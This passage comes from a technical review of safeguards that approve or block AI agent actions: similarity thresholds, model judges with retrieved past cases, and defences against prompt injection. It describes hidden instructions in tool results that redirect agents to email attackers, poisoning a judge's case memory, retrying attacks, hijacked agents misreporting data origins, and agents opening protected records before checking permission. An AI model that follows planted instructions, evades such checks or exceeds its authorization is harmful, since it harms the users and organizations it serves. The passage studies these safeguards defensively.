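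Neither study tested replacing one person's name with another's, a change that would send a refund to the wrong customer. Until someone tests this, it is safest to identify people and accounts by number and require the numbers to match exactly.

Better embedding models should reduce some of these errors. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), for example, trains existing models further on contrasting sentences that a language model wrote to illustrate negation and hedging. A check on payments, however, can already compare the important fields exactly, with very little computation. It could then use similarity only for the free text, such as the reason for a refund, and require the action to match the same approved example on both tests. Like exact comparison of dates, this goes slightly beyond the strict design.

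### Thresholds in existing systems

Frias read the code of nine components that act on a cosine threshold and found thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. A single cutoff can't suit every embedding model, because the models spread their scores differently. Frias tested five of these thresholds with nine set-ups on two tasks. The average of the accuracy on matching pairs and the accuracy on non-matching pairs never exceeded 70%, and its median was 52.5%. One popular tool accepts an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.8. On Frias's test pairs, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model.

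Semantic caches offer a larger-scale view of the trade. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) measured how often a cache reused an answer, and how often it was wrong, on two collections of queries:

| Threshold | LmArena: answers reused | LmArena: error rate | Search queries: answers reused | Search queries: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.16% | 28.1% | 4.66% |
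| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.68% | 10.9% | 1.37% |

The search queries are short and full of keywords, so many of them look alike but need different answers. At a similarity threshold of 0.99, the cache had lost most of its usefulness and still made errors. Reusing an approval is different from reusing information, but tool calls are short and dense like the search queries, so a library of approved examples might well face a similarly hard tradeoff between usefulness and errors.

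ElephantBroker uses a cosine threshold of 0.80 in one layer of its guard, but it compares the proposed action with examples of known bad actions, so a match counts against the action. It also computes BM25, a keyword score that rises with the number of shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. A BM25 score of 8.0 blocks the action, and a score of 5.0 produces a warning. Lowering these thresholds makes the guard more cautious, the opposite of the effect with a library of approved examples.

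ElephantBroker multiplies its thresholds by 0.7 under strict settings and by 1.5 under loose ones. Applying these multipliers to the cosine threshold gives 0.56 and 1.20. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so that part of the guard would never trigger under loose settings. The system also tightens its settings automatically after three warnings within five turns, which is a sensible response to repeated borderline actions. Lupascu and Lupascu report more than 2,200 software tests, which check that the components behave as designed but don't measure how often the guard misjudges an action.

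In SIEVE, the cosine similarity between the user's request and the agent's justification has very little influence. For actions that don't pass the comparison with the plan, SIEVE rescales the similarity to run from 0 to 1 and gives it a weight of 0.1 in a combined score. The language model's assessment of the action has a weight of 0.7, and the source's reliability and the tool's riskiness have 0.1 each. SIEVE approves the action if the total is at least 0.8, blocks it at 0.5 or below, and asks the user if the total falls in between. Raising the cosine similarity from 0 to 1 adds only 0.05 to the total, so even a perfect similarity could not get an action approved without support from the other signals. *SIEVE* also warns that the total is not a calibrated probability that the action is safe. Similarly, a cosine similarity of 0.90 does not mean that the action has a 90% chance of being acceptable.

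### Choosing a threshold from labelled actions

To choose a threshold, staff need a set of actions that are not in the library, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Let s(a) be an action's highest similarity to any approved example, as before, and define two error rates for each possible threshold θ:

FA(θ) = share of unacceptable actions with s(a) ≥ θ (false allows)

FH(θ) = share of acceptable actions with s(a) < θ (false holds)

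Raising θ can reduce false allows but never increase them, and can increase false holds but never reduce them. Here is an invented example with 900 acceptable and 100 unacceptable actions:

| Threshold | Acceptable actions allowed | Unacceptable actions allowed | False holds | False allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 855 | 20 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 765 | 5 | 15% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 540 | 1 | 40% | 1% |

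The result depends heavily on which unacceptable actions are in the test set. A check for refunds will easily stop an attempt to delete a database, so a set full of such actions makes the check look excellent. Most of the set should be actions that closely resemble approved examples but have a different amount, recipient or option. Frias found no such cases in the tests that came with four widely used components. People who did not build the library should write some of these cases, since Frias's repair looked good only on the data used to develop it.

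Althoubi describes each threshold as an operating point with two coordinates, applicability and safety. Applicability is the share of all actions that are both allowed by the check and correct. Safety is the share of allowed actions that are correct. In the example, a threshold of 0.90 gives an applicability of 765/1,000, or 76.5%, and a safety of 765/770, or 99.4%. Althoubi recommends setting a minimum safety and then choosing the threshold with the highest applicability that meets it.

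This makes the choice explicit, but safety measured this way depends on how common bad actions are. They make up 10% of the invented set. If they made up 1% of real proposals, safety at the same threshold would rise to 99.94% with no improvement in the check. A team that reports only this figure could easily credit the check for safety that comes from an honest agent, so it should also report FA and FH.

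Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, show how to choose a threshold without disrupting a working system. Their verifier is a model that looks at the screen before each step of an automated task and estimates the probability that the step should not run. They first ran it in shadow mode, recording its estimates without blocking anything, and labelled each run by whether the task succeeded. They then chose the lowest blocking threshold that would have interrupted no more than a set share of the successful runs, to catch as many failures as possible within that limit.

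A limit on wrong blocks suits office tasks with separate safeguards for irreversible steps, which is the setting that Suh and colleagues assume. For refunds or deletions, the limit should be on false allows instead. If ε is the highest acceptable rate, the rule becomes:

θ* = the smallest θ for which FA(θ) ≤ ε

The smallest such threshold also produces the fewest false holds. With ε at 5%, the rule selects 0.90 in the example. A person has to label each action as permitted or not. Task success would be a poor label, because an agent can complete a customer's request by paying a refund the shop should have refused.

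Suh and colleagues found that models can perform very differently at the same threshold. At a threshold of 0.78, one model wrongly interrupted at most 8.4% of correct runs in any setting, but passed 17 of 24 steps that it should have blocked. Another passed only 6 of the 24, but wrongly interrupted 9.4% to 25.0% of correct runs. Because the sample of bad steps was so small, the second model's true rate of passing them could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 47%.

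A check can also require the best candidate to have a clear lead over the next best. Althoubi's safest method for editing files makes a fuzzy replacement only if the best passage scores at least 0.90 and beats the runner-up by at least 0.20. It changed the wrong passage once in 8,320 trials, but the share of single edits it made correctly in altered files fell from 98% to 51%.

The same margin would be useless in a library of permitted actions, where the runner-up is usually another permitted action. In a library that also stores refused actions, however, a required margin δ can make the two-sided rule stricter:

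Run a only if s⁺(a) ≥ θ and s⁺(a) − s⁻(a) ≥ δ. Otherwise, ask a person.

Suppose a refund scores 0.95 against an approved example and 0.93 against a refused one. If the approved score must exceed the refused score by at least 0.05, the refund goes to a person, even though its closest match is an approval.

Different examples may also need different thresholds. A request to read a public web page can vary a great deal without harm, but a payment can't. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) describes vCache, a semantic cache that fits a separate curve to the past results of each stored answer:

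chance that the stored answer is correct at similarity s = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − m)))

Here m is the similarity at which the chance is 50%, and γ sets how steeply the chance rises with similarity. If m is 0.90 and γ is 50, a 95% chance requires a similarity of about 0.96, and a 99% chance about 0.99. vCache uses a pessimistic estimate of the chance to allow for uncertainty in the curve. Its limit on errors holds if the curve has the right shape and the queries are independent draws from one distribution, which the Good–Turing estimate also assumes.

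An example needs several labelled results before its curve is reliable, and rarely used examples may never get them. When a cache finds no match, it calls the language model, and the new answer shows whether the stored one would have been right. A person's decision on a held action can provide a label in the same way, but actions that match get labels only if staff audit a sample of them.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

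A check can make no errors in a test and still have a significant error rate. Suppose it stops all 300 unacceptable actions in a test. If it wrongly allows such actions at a true rate p, and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. In general, n trials without an error give an upper limit of roughly 3/n. A limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free trials, and a single error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

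All 300 trials must be unacceptable actions. If 1% of ordinary proposals are bad, only about three in 300 would test whether the check stops bad actions. The trials should also be independent, because 300 versions of the same wrong amount are closer to one trial than to 300. Staff must not have used the same actions to choose the threshold, since they would have picked a value that happens to suit those actions.

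Small rates add up over many actions. Suppose 1% of an agent's proposals are bad and the check lets 5% of those through, as at the threshold of 0.90 in the invented example. The probability that any one proposal is bad and runs is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005. Over 1,000 independent proposals, the chance of at least one bad execution is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The 5% error rate is uncertain because it came from 5 errors in 100 trials. With 95% confidence, the true rate is between about 2% and 11%, so the chance of a bad execution is between about 18% and 67%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a check that lets through at most about 0.5% of bad proposals, and demonstrating that rate would take about 600 trials without an error.

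An attacker who can retry does better than these averages suggest. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing and the attacker makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Limiting retries after a hold would help, as would stricter settings after repeated near misses.

The check would also hold many acceptable proposals. Out of 1,000 proposals, 990 would be acceptable and 10 would be bad. At the same threshold, the check would hold about 149 of the acceptable ones and nine or ten of the bad ones. A person would have to decide about 158 cases, and only about one in 17 would be bad. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would reduce the chance of executing a bad action from 39% to about 10%, but the person would then have to decide about 406 cases.

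Whether an error rate is tolerable depends on the size of the loss. One wrong $40 refund in 1,000 actions may cost less than the staff time needed to prevent it, whereas one deleted database could ruin the company. A single threshold for both would be needlessly strict for refunds or much too loose for deletions.

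## Letting a model judge the action with examples in view

A similarity score doesn't show which differences between two actions matter. A second architecture keeps the search but gives the decision to a model judge. The search finds a few stored cases close to the proposed action, and software puts them in the judge's prompt with the action and often a written policy. The judge decides whether to allow the action or send it to a person.

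### From permission to evidence

In the strict design, approving an example in effect approves every action that matches it. A model judge instead uses the example as evidence of what the organization accepts. Suppose the agent proposes a refund of 4,000 dollars and the closest example is a refund of 40 dollars. Their similarity may be above the threshold, but a judge that reads both records can compare the amounts and refer the decision to a person.

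The same freedom lets the judge approve an action that no example supports. If the agent offers a year's free shipping and the library holds only refunds, the strict design finds no match. A judge might allow the offer on the grounds that free shipping costs less than a refund. That may be sensible, but nobody at the shop has agreed to it.

A judge is also less predictable than a threshold. In the strict design, a new approval can only widen what the agent may do, but with a judge it could also make the check stricter about some actions, for instance by pushing a more favourable case out of the prompt. A judge's verdict on the same request can also differ between runs, while a fixed similarity formula gives the same answer every time. Yao and colleagues deliberately selected 65 borderline requests, which the model DeepSeek had approved in 25% to 75% of four trial decisions without any past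 cases in view. When the model decided each request 34 more times, its approval rate stayed in that range for 24 of them.

A shop could require both a match and the judge's agreement:

Run a only if s(a) ≥ θ and the judge allows a. Otherwise, ask a person.

An action would still have to match the library to run, and the judge could only veto it. In the invented test set of 900 acceptable and 100 unacceptable actions, a threshold of 0.90 allowed 765 acceptable actions and 5 unacceptable ones. If the judge vetoed 4 of those 5 and wrongly vetoed 5% of the 765, one unacceptable action would run and about 38 more acceptable ones would go to a person. Raising the threshold to 0.95 also let one unacceptable action through, but it held 225 more acceptable ones. The veto is therefore attractive if the judge is reasonably accurate on actions that already match. None of the systems described below works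 this way.

### Class-RAG and its successors

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses retrieved examples to moderate content, mainly prompts for image generators. For each prompt, it finds the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, each with a label and a short explanation. A small language model, fine-tuned to use such examples, then estimates the probability that the prompt is unsafe.

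The system's main attraction was that staff could change its behaviour by editing the library. Chen and colleagues scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. On an unfamiliar collection of prompts, adding examples from that collection to the library raised the score from 0.229 to 0.791 without retraining. Most of the benefit came from the first two examples. Averaged over plain and disguised versions of the prompts, the score was 0.303 with no examples, 0.632 with two and 0.721 with eight.

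Chen and colleagues also reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations. The model changed its verdict from safe to unsafe on 99.49% of the safe prompts, but from unsafe to safe on only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the underlying model's safety training. Such a judge offers some protection against a careless approval. But it may also hold an action that the organization has explicitly approved if the action looks dangerous in general, such as a security team running attack tools on its own network.

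Later work has altered or removed the judge. *Classification is a RAG problem*, a 2025 case study on hate speech, treats additional training as optional. *CARO* (2026) objects that Class-RAG can reason only by analogy with whatever its database contains. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the stored cases themselves to decide. Their system, CaseLaw, sorts social media posts into four levels of risk for hostility between men and women. It searches a library of 40,000 cases for the 16 nearest to the post and keeps each one whose similarity reaches a threshold set for that case. The post gets the most common label among those kept. If no case qualifies, a person reviews the post, as in the strict design, although CaseLaw's library also contains violations.

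A policy change then altered the correct labels of 20% of the posts. Once its library had the new labels, CaseLaw's average precision (the share of posts given a label that deserve it) fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%. Class-RAG's fell from 79.5% to 66.0%, even though it also used an editable library, perhaps because its trained judge still reflected the old policy. The comparison comes from CaseLaw's developers. About one in six of CaseLaw's labels was still wrong, which is far too many for a check on payments.

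CaseLaw also supports putting cases into a standard form. On a balanced set of 2,000 posts, precision for the safe label was 66.0% when Lu and colleagues embedded the raw content and 85.6% when a specially trained model first organized it into fields. But a general model may fill in the fields differently each time. When GPT-6.1-sol filled them in, the five nearest cases changed across five runs for 11.6% of safe posts.

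### Showing past cases to the agent

Sadhu, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2024), in *ATHENA*, gave past cases to the agent itself. Each case is a trajectory, a record of an agent's reasoning and actions during a task. Before a new task, the software retrieves one safe and one unsafe trajectory from similar tasks. Sadhu and colleagues generated 150 scenarios for the memory and 30 for testing, with a language model imitating the tools. The table shows the share of test runs that were safe:

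| Agent's model | No examples | Random pair | Relevant pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Irrelevant examples made two of the four models less safe than no examples. Relevant ones helped every model, but with 30 test cases, a difference of 0.10 is only about three runs. GPT-3.5-Turbo also did slightly better with a pair of examples than with a single example of either kind, which scored 0.62.

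Athena uses a separate critic model that comments on each step and can stop the run if the agent persists with an unsafe action. For GPT-3.5-Turbo with relevant pairs, adding the critic raised the safety rate from 0.68 to 0.86 but lowered the helpfulness rate from 0.65 to 0.48. The more recent SHE takes a similar approach. Other systems show past cases to a separate judge instead.

### How AgentAuditor works

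*AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes such a judge, which labels records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe in three stages, all using the same language model.

The first stage builds a feature memory. The model reads each record and describes the scenario (such as online shopping), the type of risk and the agent's behaviour. Software computes one embedding for the full record and one for each description.

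In the second stage, the system groups records with similar embeddings and takes the one nearest the centre of each group as a representative case. For R-Judge, an existing test set with 564 records, this produced 24 cases. The model receives each case with its correct label, which people assigned, and writes reasoning that leads to that label. The system stores this reasoning with the case.

The third stage judges a new record. The system first finds the eight stored cases whose full text is most similar to it. It then ranks these eight by a weighted sum:

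score = w₁ × scenario similarity + w₂ × risk similarity + w₃ × behaviour similarity

The top three cases from the search go into the prompt with their stored reasoning, and the model gives its verdict. The model describes the new record's risk before it has seen any cases, so if it misreads the risk, the search may return cases that support the misreading.

To test the system, Luo and colleagues created ASSEBench, which has 817 records about security (deliberate attacks) and 1,476 about safety (unintended harm). In two further versions of the safety set, experts relabelled the ambiguous records by a strict or a lenient standard. The baselines were ten general models without the memory and two models trained specifically for safety judgments, Llama-Guard-3 and ShieldAgent. All ten general models became more accurate with the memory on every set. The best results came from Gemini 2.0 Flash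 Thinking:

| Test set | Gemini alone | Gemini with AgentAuditor | ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 81.2% | 96.1% | 81.4% |
| ASSEBench security | 72.3% | 93.2% | 84.0% |
| ASSEBench safety | 67.8% | 90.9% | 85.1% |
| Safety, strict labels | 68.0% | 91.3% | 84.5% |
| Safety, lenient labels | 82.6% | 91.4% | 76.5% |

The paper reports the gains as relative percentages, which makes them look even larger. Human experts, working alone on samples of 50 records, averaged 95.7% on R-Judge and 94.0% on the safety set, so AgentAuditor matched them on the first but not quite on the second. At least one published score is doubtful, because the paper gives Qwen-2.5-32B with the memory an accuracy of 95.6% on R-Judge in one place and 79.1% in another. The higher figure is the same as the one for a different model, QwQ-32B.

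AgentAuditor evaluates records of actions that have already run. Such a record may show what an action did, whereas a check before the action runs has to decide from the proposal alone, so these accuracies may not carry over. Time also matters more for a live check, and judging R-Judge with QwQ-32B took 5.79 hours of processor time with the memory, compared with 2.72 without it.

*Workerville* (2026), a study of agent safety in organizations, reuses the design with larger memories. Each of its three judges has its own definition of unsafe behaviour and a memory of between 238 and 477 human-reviewed cases. The judges assess the agent's observable actions instead of its stated intent, and they also work from recorded episodes.

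### What retrieval adds to the model

To separate the effect of the cases from that of the model, Luo and colleagues changed what Gemini saw while judging R-Judge:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three best-ranked cases, with reasoning | 96.1% |
| Cases ranked fourth to sixth, with reasoning | 91.3% |
| Three best-ranked cases, without reasoning | 83.3% |
| Three random cases, with reasoning | 82.8% |
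| No cases | 81.2% |
| No cases, but an instruction to reason step by step | 77.8% |
| All stored cases, with reasoning | 72.0% |

Neither similar cases nor written reasoning helped much alone, but together they added about 15 points, so a library for a judge should record why each action was approved. A similarity check doesn't use that information. The judge did worse with every example in view than with none, so it is still useful to search for similar cases even when the whole library would fit in the prompt.

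Wrong labels considerably reduce accuracy. When Luo and colleagues reversed the labels of 6 of the 24 stored cases, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 83.3%. This removed about six-sevenths of the gain over the model alone, though they describe the system as robust because its accuracy stayed above the model's 81.2%. With half the labels wrong, the system did worse than the model alone. Poisoning two of the 24 cases with deliberately misleading reasoning reduced accuracy to 89.4%. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such judges, also warns that memory in one earlier system brought limited benefit and may have spread errors.

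Examples very similar to the case under review can mislead a judge even when their labels are right. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave models ten past examples of each kind of violation on the social network Bluesky, plus ten safe posts. The models flagged too many posts when the examples were those nearest to the post under review, and did better with typical examples of each violation. A judge that sees only approved actions, all closely resembling the proposed one, may have the opposite bias and approve too readily. Including refused actions would give it something to compare the approved ones with.

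### Matching known risks first

*ALRPHFS* (Xiang, Zhang and Chen, 2025) combines matching with judgment, but its library describes what an agent should not do. A model extracts general risk patterns from records of harmful behaviour. One pattern covers agents that follow a third party's planted instructions to share sensitive information. At first it also matched an agent that had only reported such instructions to its user, so the system reworded the pattern to exclude reporting.

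Before an action runs, the system describes it in similarly general terms and compares it with the patterns:

s = αb + (1 − α)c

Here b is the rescaled BM25 keyword score, c is the cosine similarity, and α, a number from 0 to 1, sets the balance between them. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the action immediately. Otherwise, a model reviews the action more slowly, blocking it if it is clearly harmful and allowing it if it is clearly safe. In uncertain cases, reversible actions go ahead under monitoring, while irreversible ones need further verification.

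A match therefore stops an action, the reverse of the strict design. When nothing matches, a model decides instead of a person. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, a 2025 paper on research agents, gives past cases a milder role. If a similar case was high-risk or its classification was uncertain, the guard raises its threshold for involving a person and reasons for longer.

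Xiang and colleagues removed parts of their system to measure what each contributed:

| Version | Harmful runs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 21.8% | 21.7% |
| Without the model's slower reasoning | 52.1% | 11.3% |
| Without removal of duplicate patterns | 30.8% | 26.1% |

Matching alone missed more than half of the harmful runs. Adding the model's reasoning reduced that share by about 30 percentage points but raised false alarms by about 10. The system still missed more than a fifth of harmful runs, which is too many for it to be the only check on payments or databases.

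Duplicate records don't change the score in the strict design, but they matter here because the judge sees only a few retrieved records. If three of those are copies of the same refund, there is less room for a case that would have revealed a relevant difference.

### Would a stronger judge make the library unnecessary?

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or early 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. A current model can easily distinguish 4,000 dollars from 40, and can recognize that deleting a live database is dangerous without a past case. In AgentAuditor's results, the memory added less when the model was already accurate. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 90.0% to 93.8% on the lenient safety set, but from 68.7% to 89.6% on the security set.

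Much of the benefit also came from cases outside the test set. With cases from R-Judge, Gemini's accuracy on the ASSEBench safety set rose from 67.8% to 86.1%, and cases from the safety set itself added only another 4.8 points. The R-Judge cases must have helped mainly by showing the model how to reason about risk, which a stronger model may already be able to do.

But whether a shop permits a certain refund is a fact about that shop. One shop may refund a broken lamp without question, while another requires a photograph first. Suppose a share q of shops would permit a given refund, and a judge sees only the refund. It has no way to tell the shops apart, so its average accuracy across them can be at most:

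the larger of q and 1 − q

If 60% of shops permit the refund, no judge, however capable, can be right more than 60% of the time without information about the particular shop.

ASSEBench's strict and lenient labels provide some evidence that cases can supply this information. Without the memory, Gemini scored 68.0% on the strict labels and 82.6% on the lenient ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the strict labels (83.5%) than on the lenient ones (74.1%). When each model saw cases labelled by the relevant standard, Gemini scored about 91% on both sets, and Claude scored 92.0% on the strict set and 86.0% on the lenient one. The agent records were the same in both sets, so the models had to learn from the cases which standard to apply. These were general standards of caution, not one company's rules, but the same principle applies.

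A written policy can also tell a judge about local standards. Majumdar and colleagues compared a written policy with typical past decisions on 1,000 random Bluesky posts, using F1, which combines precision with the share of violations found. The best model, Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the past decisions. Both beat brief definitions of the violations. Only about 27 of the posts were violations, too few for the 0.01 difference to be meaningful, but the examples cost 2.7 times as much to process with Gemini and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6. If an organization can write down its standards fully, a capable judge may not need many examples. Examples are more useful for standards that staff apply consistently but have never managed to put into words.

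Judging an action can require local facts that appear in neither policies nor past cases. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks agent actions against formal policies, notes that whether a refund is allowed may depend on records in the shop's systems, earlier actions and prior authorization. *Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly bases the decision on the agent's authority and what has already happened in the transaction. Even a strong judge needs current data to determine whether the shop has already paid.

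Predicting that permission would be given is also different from having it. An employee may correctly guess that the head of customer service would approve a 4,000-dollar refund, but that doesn't authorize the employee to pay it. If the shop later decides to stop allowing such refunds, deleting every matching example withdraws the permission in the strict design. With a judge, deleting them removes some evidence, but the judge may still approve the same refund because it seems reasonable.

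## How the situation changes what an approval covers

Suppose the shop's library contains the approved 40-dollar refund for a broken lamp, and the agent proposes a refund that matches it exactly. Whether the shop should pay still depends on facts outside the tool call:

| What is different | Why the refund is wrong | What the check has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The card number came from an email that anyone could have sent | The money may go to a thief | The customer's request and the origin of each argument |
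| The shop paid the same refund an hour ago | The customer gets the money twice | The state of the payment records |
| The shop changed its refund policy yesterday | Nobody has approved this refund under the new policy | The time and the policy in force |
| The agent has just replaced the customer's registered card | The refund may complete a theft that began earlier | The agent's earlier steps |

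In all four cases, the tool call can be identical to one for a legitimate refund. Unless the standard form includes the facts in the table, all these refunds get the same similarity score, so no threshold can separate them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) therefore treats security as a relation between an action and its context instead of a property of the action. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of deleting file 13, which is legitimate if the user wants it and an attack if the instruction was hidden in an untrusted document.

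### What the check has to compare

Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, built 142 pairs of simulated office tasks to test this. Each pair has an authorized and an unauthorized version, which differ in a business record, such as whether a new payee has passed verification. In 140 pairs, the agent starts with identical inputs in both versions. A program that reads only these inputs, and always answers the same input in the same way, gets at most one version of such a pair right. If it allows requests at random with probability p, it gets both versions right with probability:

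p(1 − p)

This is never more than 25%, which it reaches when p is 0.5.

The check can take the situation into account through the conditions stored with each approved example:

An approved example covers a proposed action only if the cosine similarity between their embeddings meets a set threshold and every condition stored with the example holds now. If no example covers the action, the system asks a person instead of running it.

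The conditions can cover everything in the table's last column. Like exact date comparison, they go beyond the strict design. Adding the same facts to the embedded text would be a poor substitute, because changing a single detail may barely affect the score.

Checking some conditions requires more history than checking others. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts policies by the information a monitor needs to apply them. For example, a monitor can enforce a maximum refund amount using only the current call. To check that the refund goes to a card the order system returned earlier in the run, it also needs the earlier steps, and to prevent two refunds within 30 days, it needs the times of those steps as well. The paper's formal monitors don't cover conditions that depend on the meaning of free text, such as whether an email describes a broken lamp.

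Other facts that decide whether an action is allowed appear in neither the call nor the conversation. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a model's unaided judgment as unreliable in such cases, so something has to look the facts up. In DeputyBench, the agents did this themselves. To pass a pair of authorized and unauthorized versions, an agent had to complete the authorized task and commit no violation in either version. The best of 11 model configurations, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the main set of 100 pairs. In 78.3% of violations in the unauthorized versions, the agent had opened a protected record before finding out whether it had permission. Only 9.3% were wrong decisions by agents that had already seen enough evidence.

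Zhao and Lin then gave four models a short list of the conditions to confirm, without the answers. On 12 pairs with protected records, the models' success rates rose from 30.6–86.1% to 97.2–100%. The test didn't include a separate check, but the result is a good reason to store, with each approved example, a list of facts to look up. The check itself could also read protected records prematurely. For example, it may break a privacy rule if it opens a customer's bank details before every refund to confirm that the payment is allowed.

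### Where each argument came from

Agents often have to take arguments from material that they can't fully trust. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, the file's identifier has to come from a search. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) contrasts this with a search result that also contains an instruction to send a copy to an attacker. The identifier fills in an action that the user requested, whereas the instruction would add a new one.

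The paper's system, SARA, has a language model read each tool result without seeing the user's goal and record any action or argument urged in the text. Once such text has appeared, every later action with outside effects must fall within what the user authorized. Successful earlier steps that SARA allowed can supply details, such as a file's identifier, but can't widen that authorization. If an argument urged in the text appears again later, SARA doesn't count the repetition as support for it. On two benchmarks and with two models, SARA reduced the success rate of attacks from between 15.8% and 33.3% to at most 0.63%. Under attack, the agents completed at least as many of their users' tasks with SARA as without it.

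SARA clears its records after each task, so it has no library of approvals. But a library built from logs needs a similar rule that repetition alone doesn't count as approval. For example, a card number isn't an approved destination just because it appears in ten old refunds.

### How Agent-Sentry works

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) describes a defence that learns from past runs which origins are normal for argument values. For each argument, the agent reports the source (the user's request or an earlier tool call) and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The defence treats tools that read outside material, such as emails, as untrusted and the user's contact list as trusted. It then passes each proposed action through up to three layers.

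The structural classifier looks at the pattern of steps and origins, without interpreting what the agent has read. One version uses XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, on 17 measurements, such as the share of arguments from untrusted sources. It estimates the probability that the action is part of an attack. It allows the action if the probability is below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and otherwise passes it to the next layer.

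A rule-based version applies eleven hand-written tests, such as whether every sensitive value appears word for word in the user's request. A search through labelled runs finds combinations of test results that occurred only in legitimate actions, only in attacks, or in both. An action goes to the next layer if it fits a combination that occurred in both, or if it fits both a legitimate-only combination and an attack-only one.

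That layer lists the argument values that each tool received in legitimate runs, such as recipients, account numbers and passwords. An uncertain action can run if its values are on the list and come from trusted sources. The list leaves out amounts because they vary too much, so it would not stop a $4,000 refund to a known account.

A model judge decides the remaining cases. It receives the user's request, the proposed call, the reported origins, a few earlier steps and excerpts from the untrusted material. It should allow an account number from a bill that the user asked the agent to pay, but block one from a passage that gives the agent orders. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic fake invoice could get past the judge.

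One test case involves a contact called Lily White, whom some users ask the agent to email. In another run, the user asks only to delete a calendar event, but a hidden instruction tells the agent to email her a message the attacker wrote. A list of permitted addresses would either include hers and let the attack through or exclude it and block the legitimate emails. Agent-Sentry records that the address came from an untrusted source, and the judge blocks the email because the user never asked for one.

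### How well Agent-Sentry performed

The researchers collected 5,380 recorded runs from seven agents, of which 3,299 were legitimate and 2,081 were successful attacks. They fitted the system on four fifths of the runs and tested it on the rest, keeping reworded versions of the same task in the same group. The XGBoost version allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs, blocked 96.8% of attacks and sent 3.1% of decisions to the judge. The rule-based version allowed 89.3% of legitimate runs, blocked 95.3% of attacks and sent 31.0% of decisions to the judge. The shopping agent, which is closest to the refund example, was harder to protect. For that agent, the XGBoost version allowed 93.7% of legitimate runs, blocked 90.3% of attacks and sent 15.0% of decisions to the judge.

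The tasks for these agents came from two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which the researchers had extended. Results on the original tasks were weaker:

| Fitted on | Tested on | XGBoost: legitimate runs allowed | XGBoost: attacks blocked | Rules: legitimate runs allowed | Rules: attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New benchmark | Other runs from the new benchmark | 96.4% | 96.8% | 89.3% | 95.3% |
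| New benchmark | Original benchmarks | 64.4% | 90.9% | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Original benchmarks | Other runs from the original benchmarks | 69.1% | 91.2% | 87.1% | 93.2% |

The original benchmarks yielded only 126 legitimate runs, too few for XGBoost to learn from even with some added from the new benchmark. Users in the original benchmarks also tend to give instructions like "read the file and pay the bill", where every sensitive detail comes from a file or email, as it does in an attack. A shop whose customers send card numbers by email would have the same problem.

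The paper's headline results for the original benchmarks are higher. The rules blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs according to the abstract, or 95.4% according to the introduction. Both figures for legitimate runs also appear in the tables. The researchers fitted and tested these rules on the same runs, so the 87.1% and 93.2% in the last row are a better guide to new cases.

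On the new benchmark, the judge did about as well alone as with the other layers, allowing 98.0% of legitimate runs and blocking 95.4% of attacks. With an untuned prompt, those figures fell to 82.0% and 75.5%. The other layers therefore add little accuracy to a well-prompted judge, but they save time. The judge alone adds about 2.4 seconds to an average run, compared with 0.07 seconds for the full XGBoost system. With the other layers in place, attackers can also rarely get their text to the judge.

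Unlike the strict design, Agent-Sentry learns from attacks as well as legitimate runs. Its rule-based classifier allows an action when no learned combination fits, whereas the strict design would ask a person. Doubtful cases go to a model, so nobody can approve an unusual but legitimate action.

The agent also reports the origins itself, and a hijacked agent could misreport them. Agent-Sentry compares some reports with the text of the supposed source, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For a refund, the check could compare the card with the one stored with the order instead of relying on the agent. The tests replayed recorded runs, so they don't show what an agent would do after a block or how attackers would adapt.

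### Refunds that the shop has already paid

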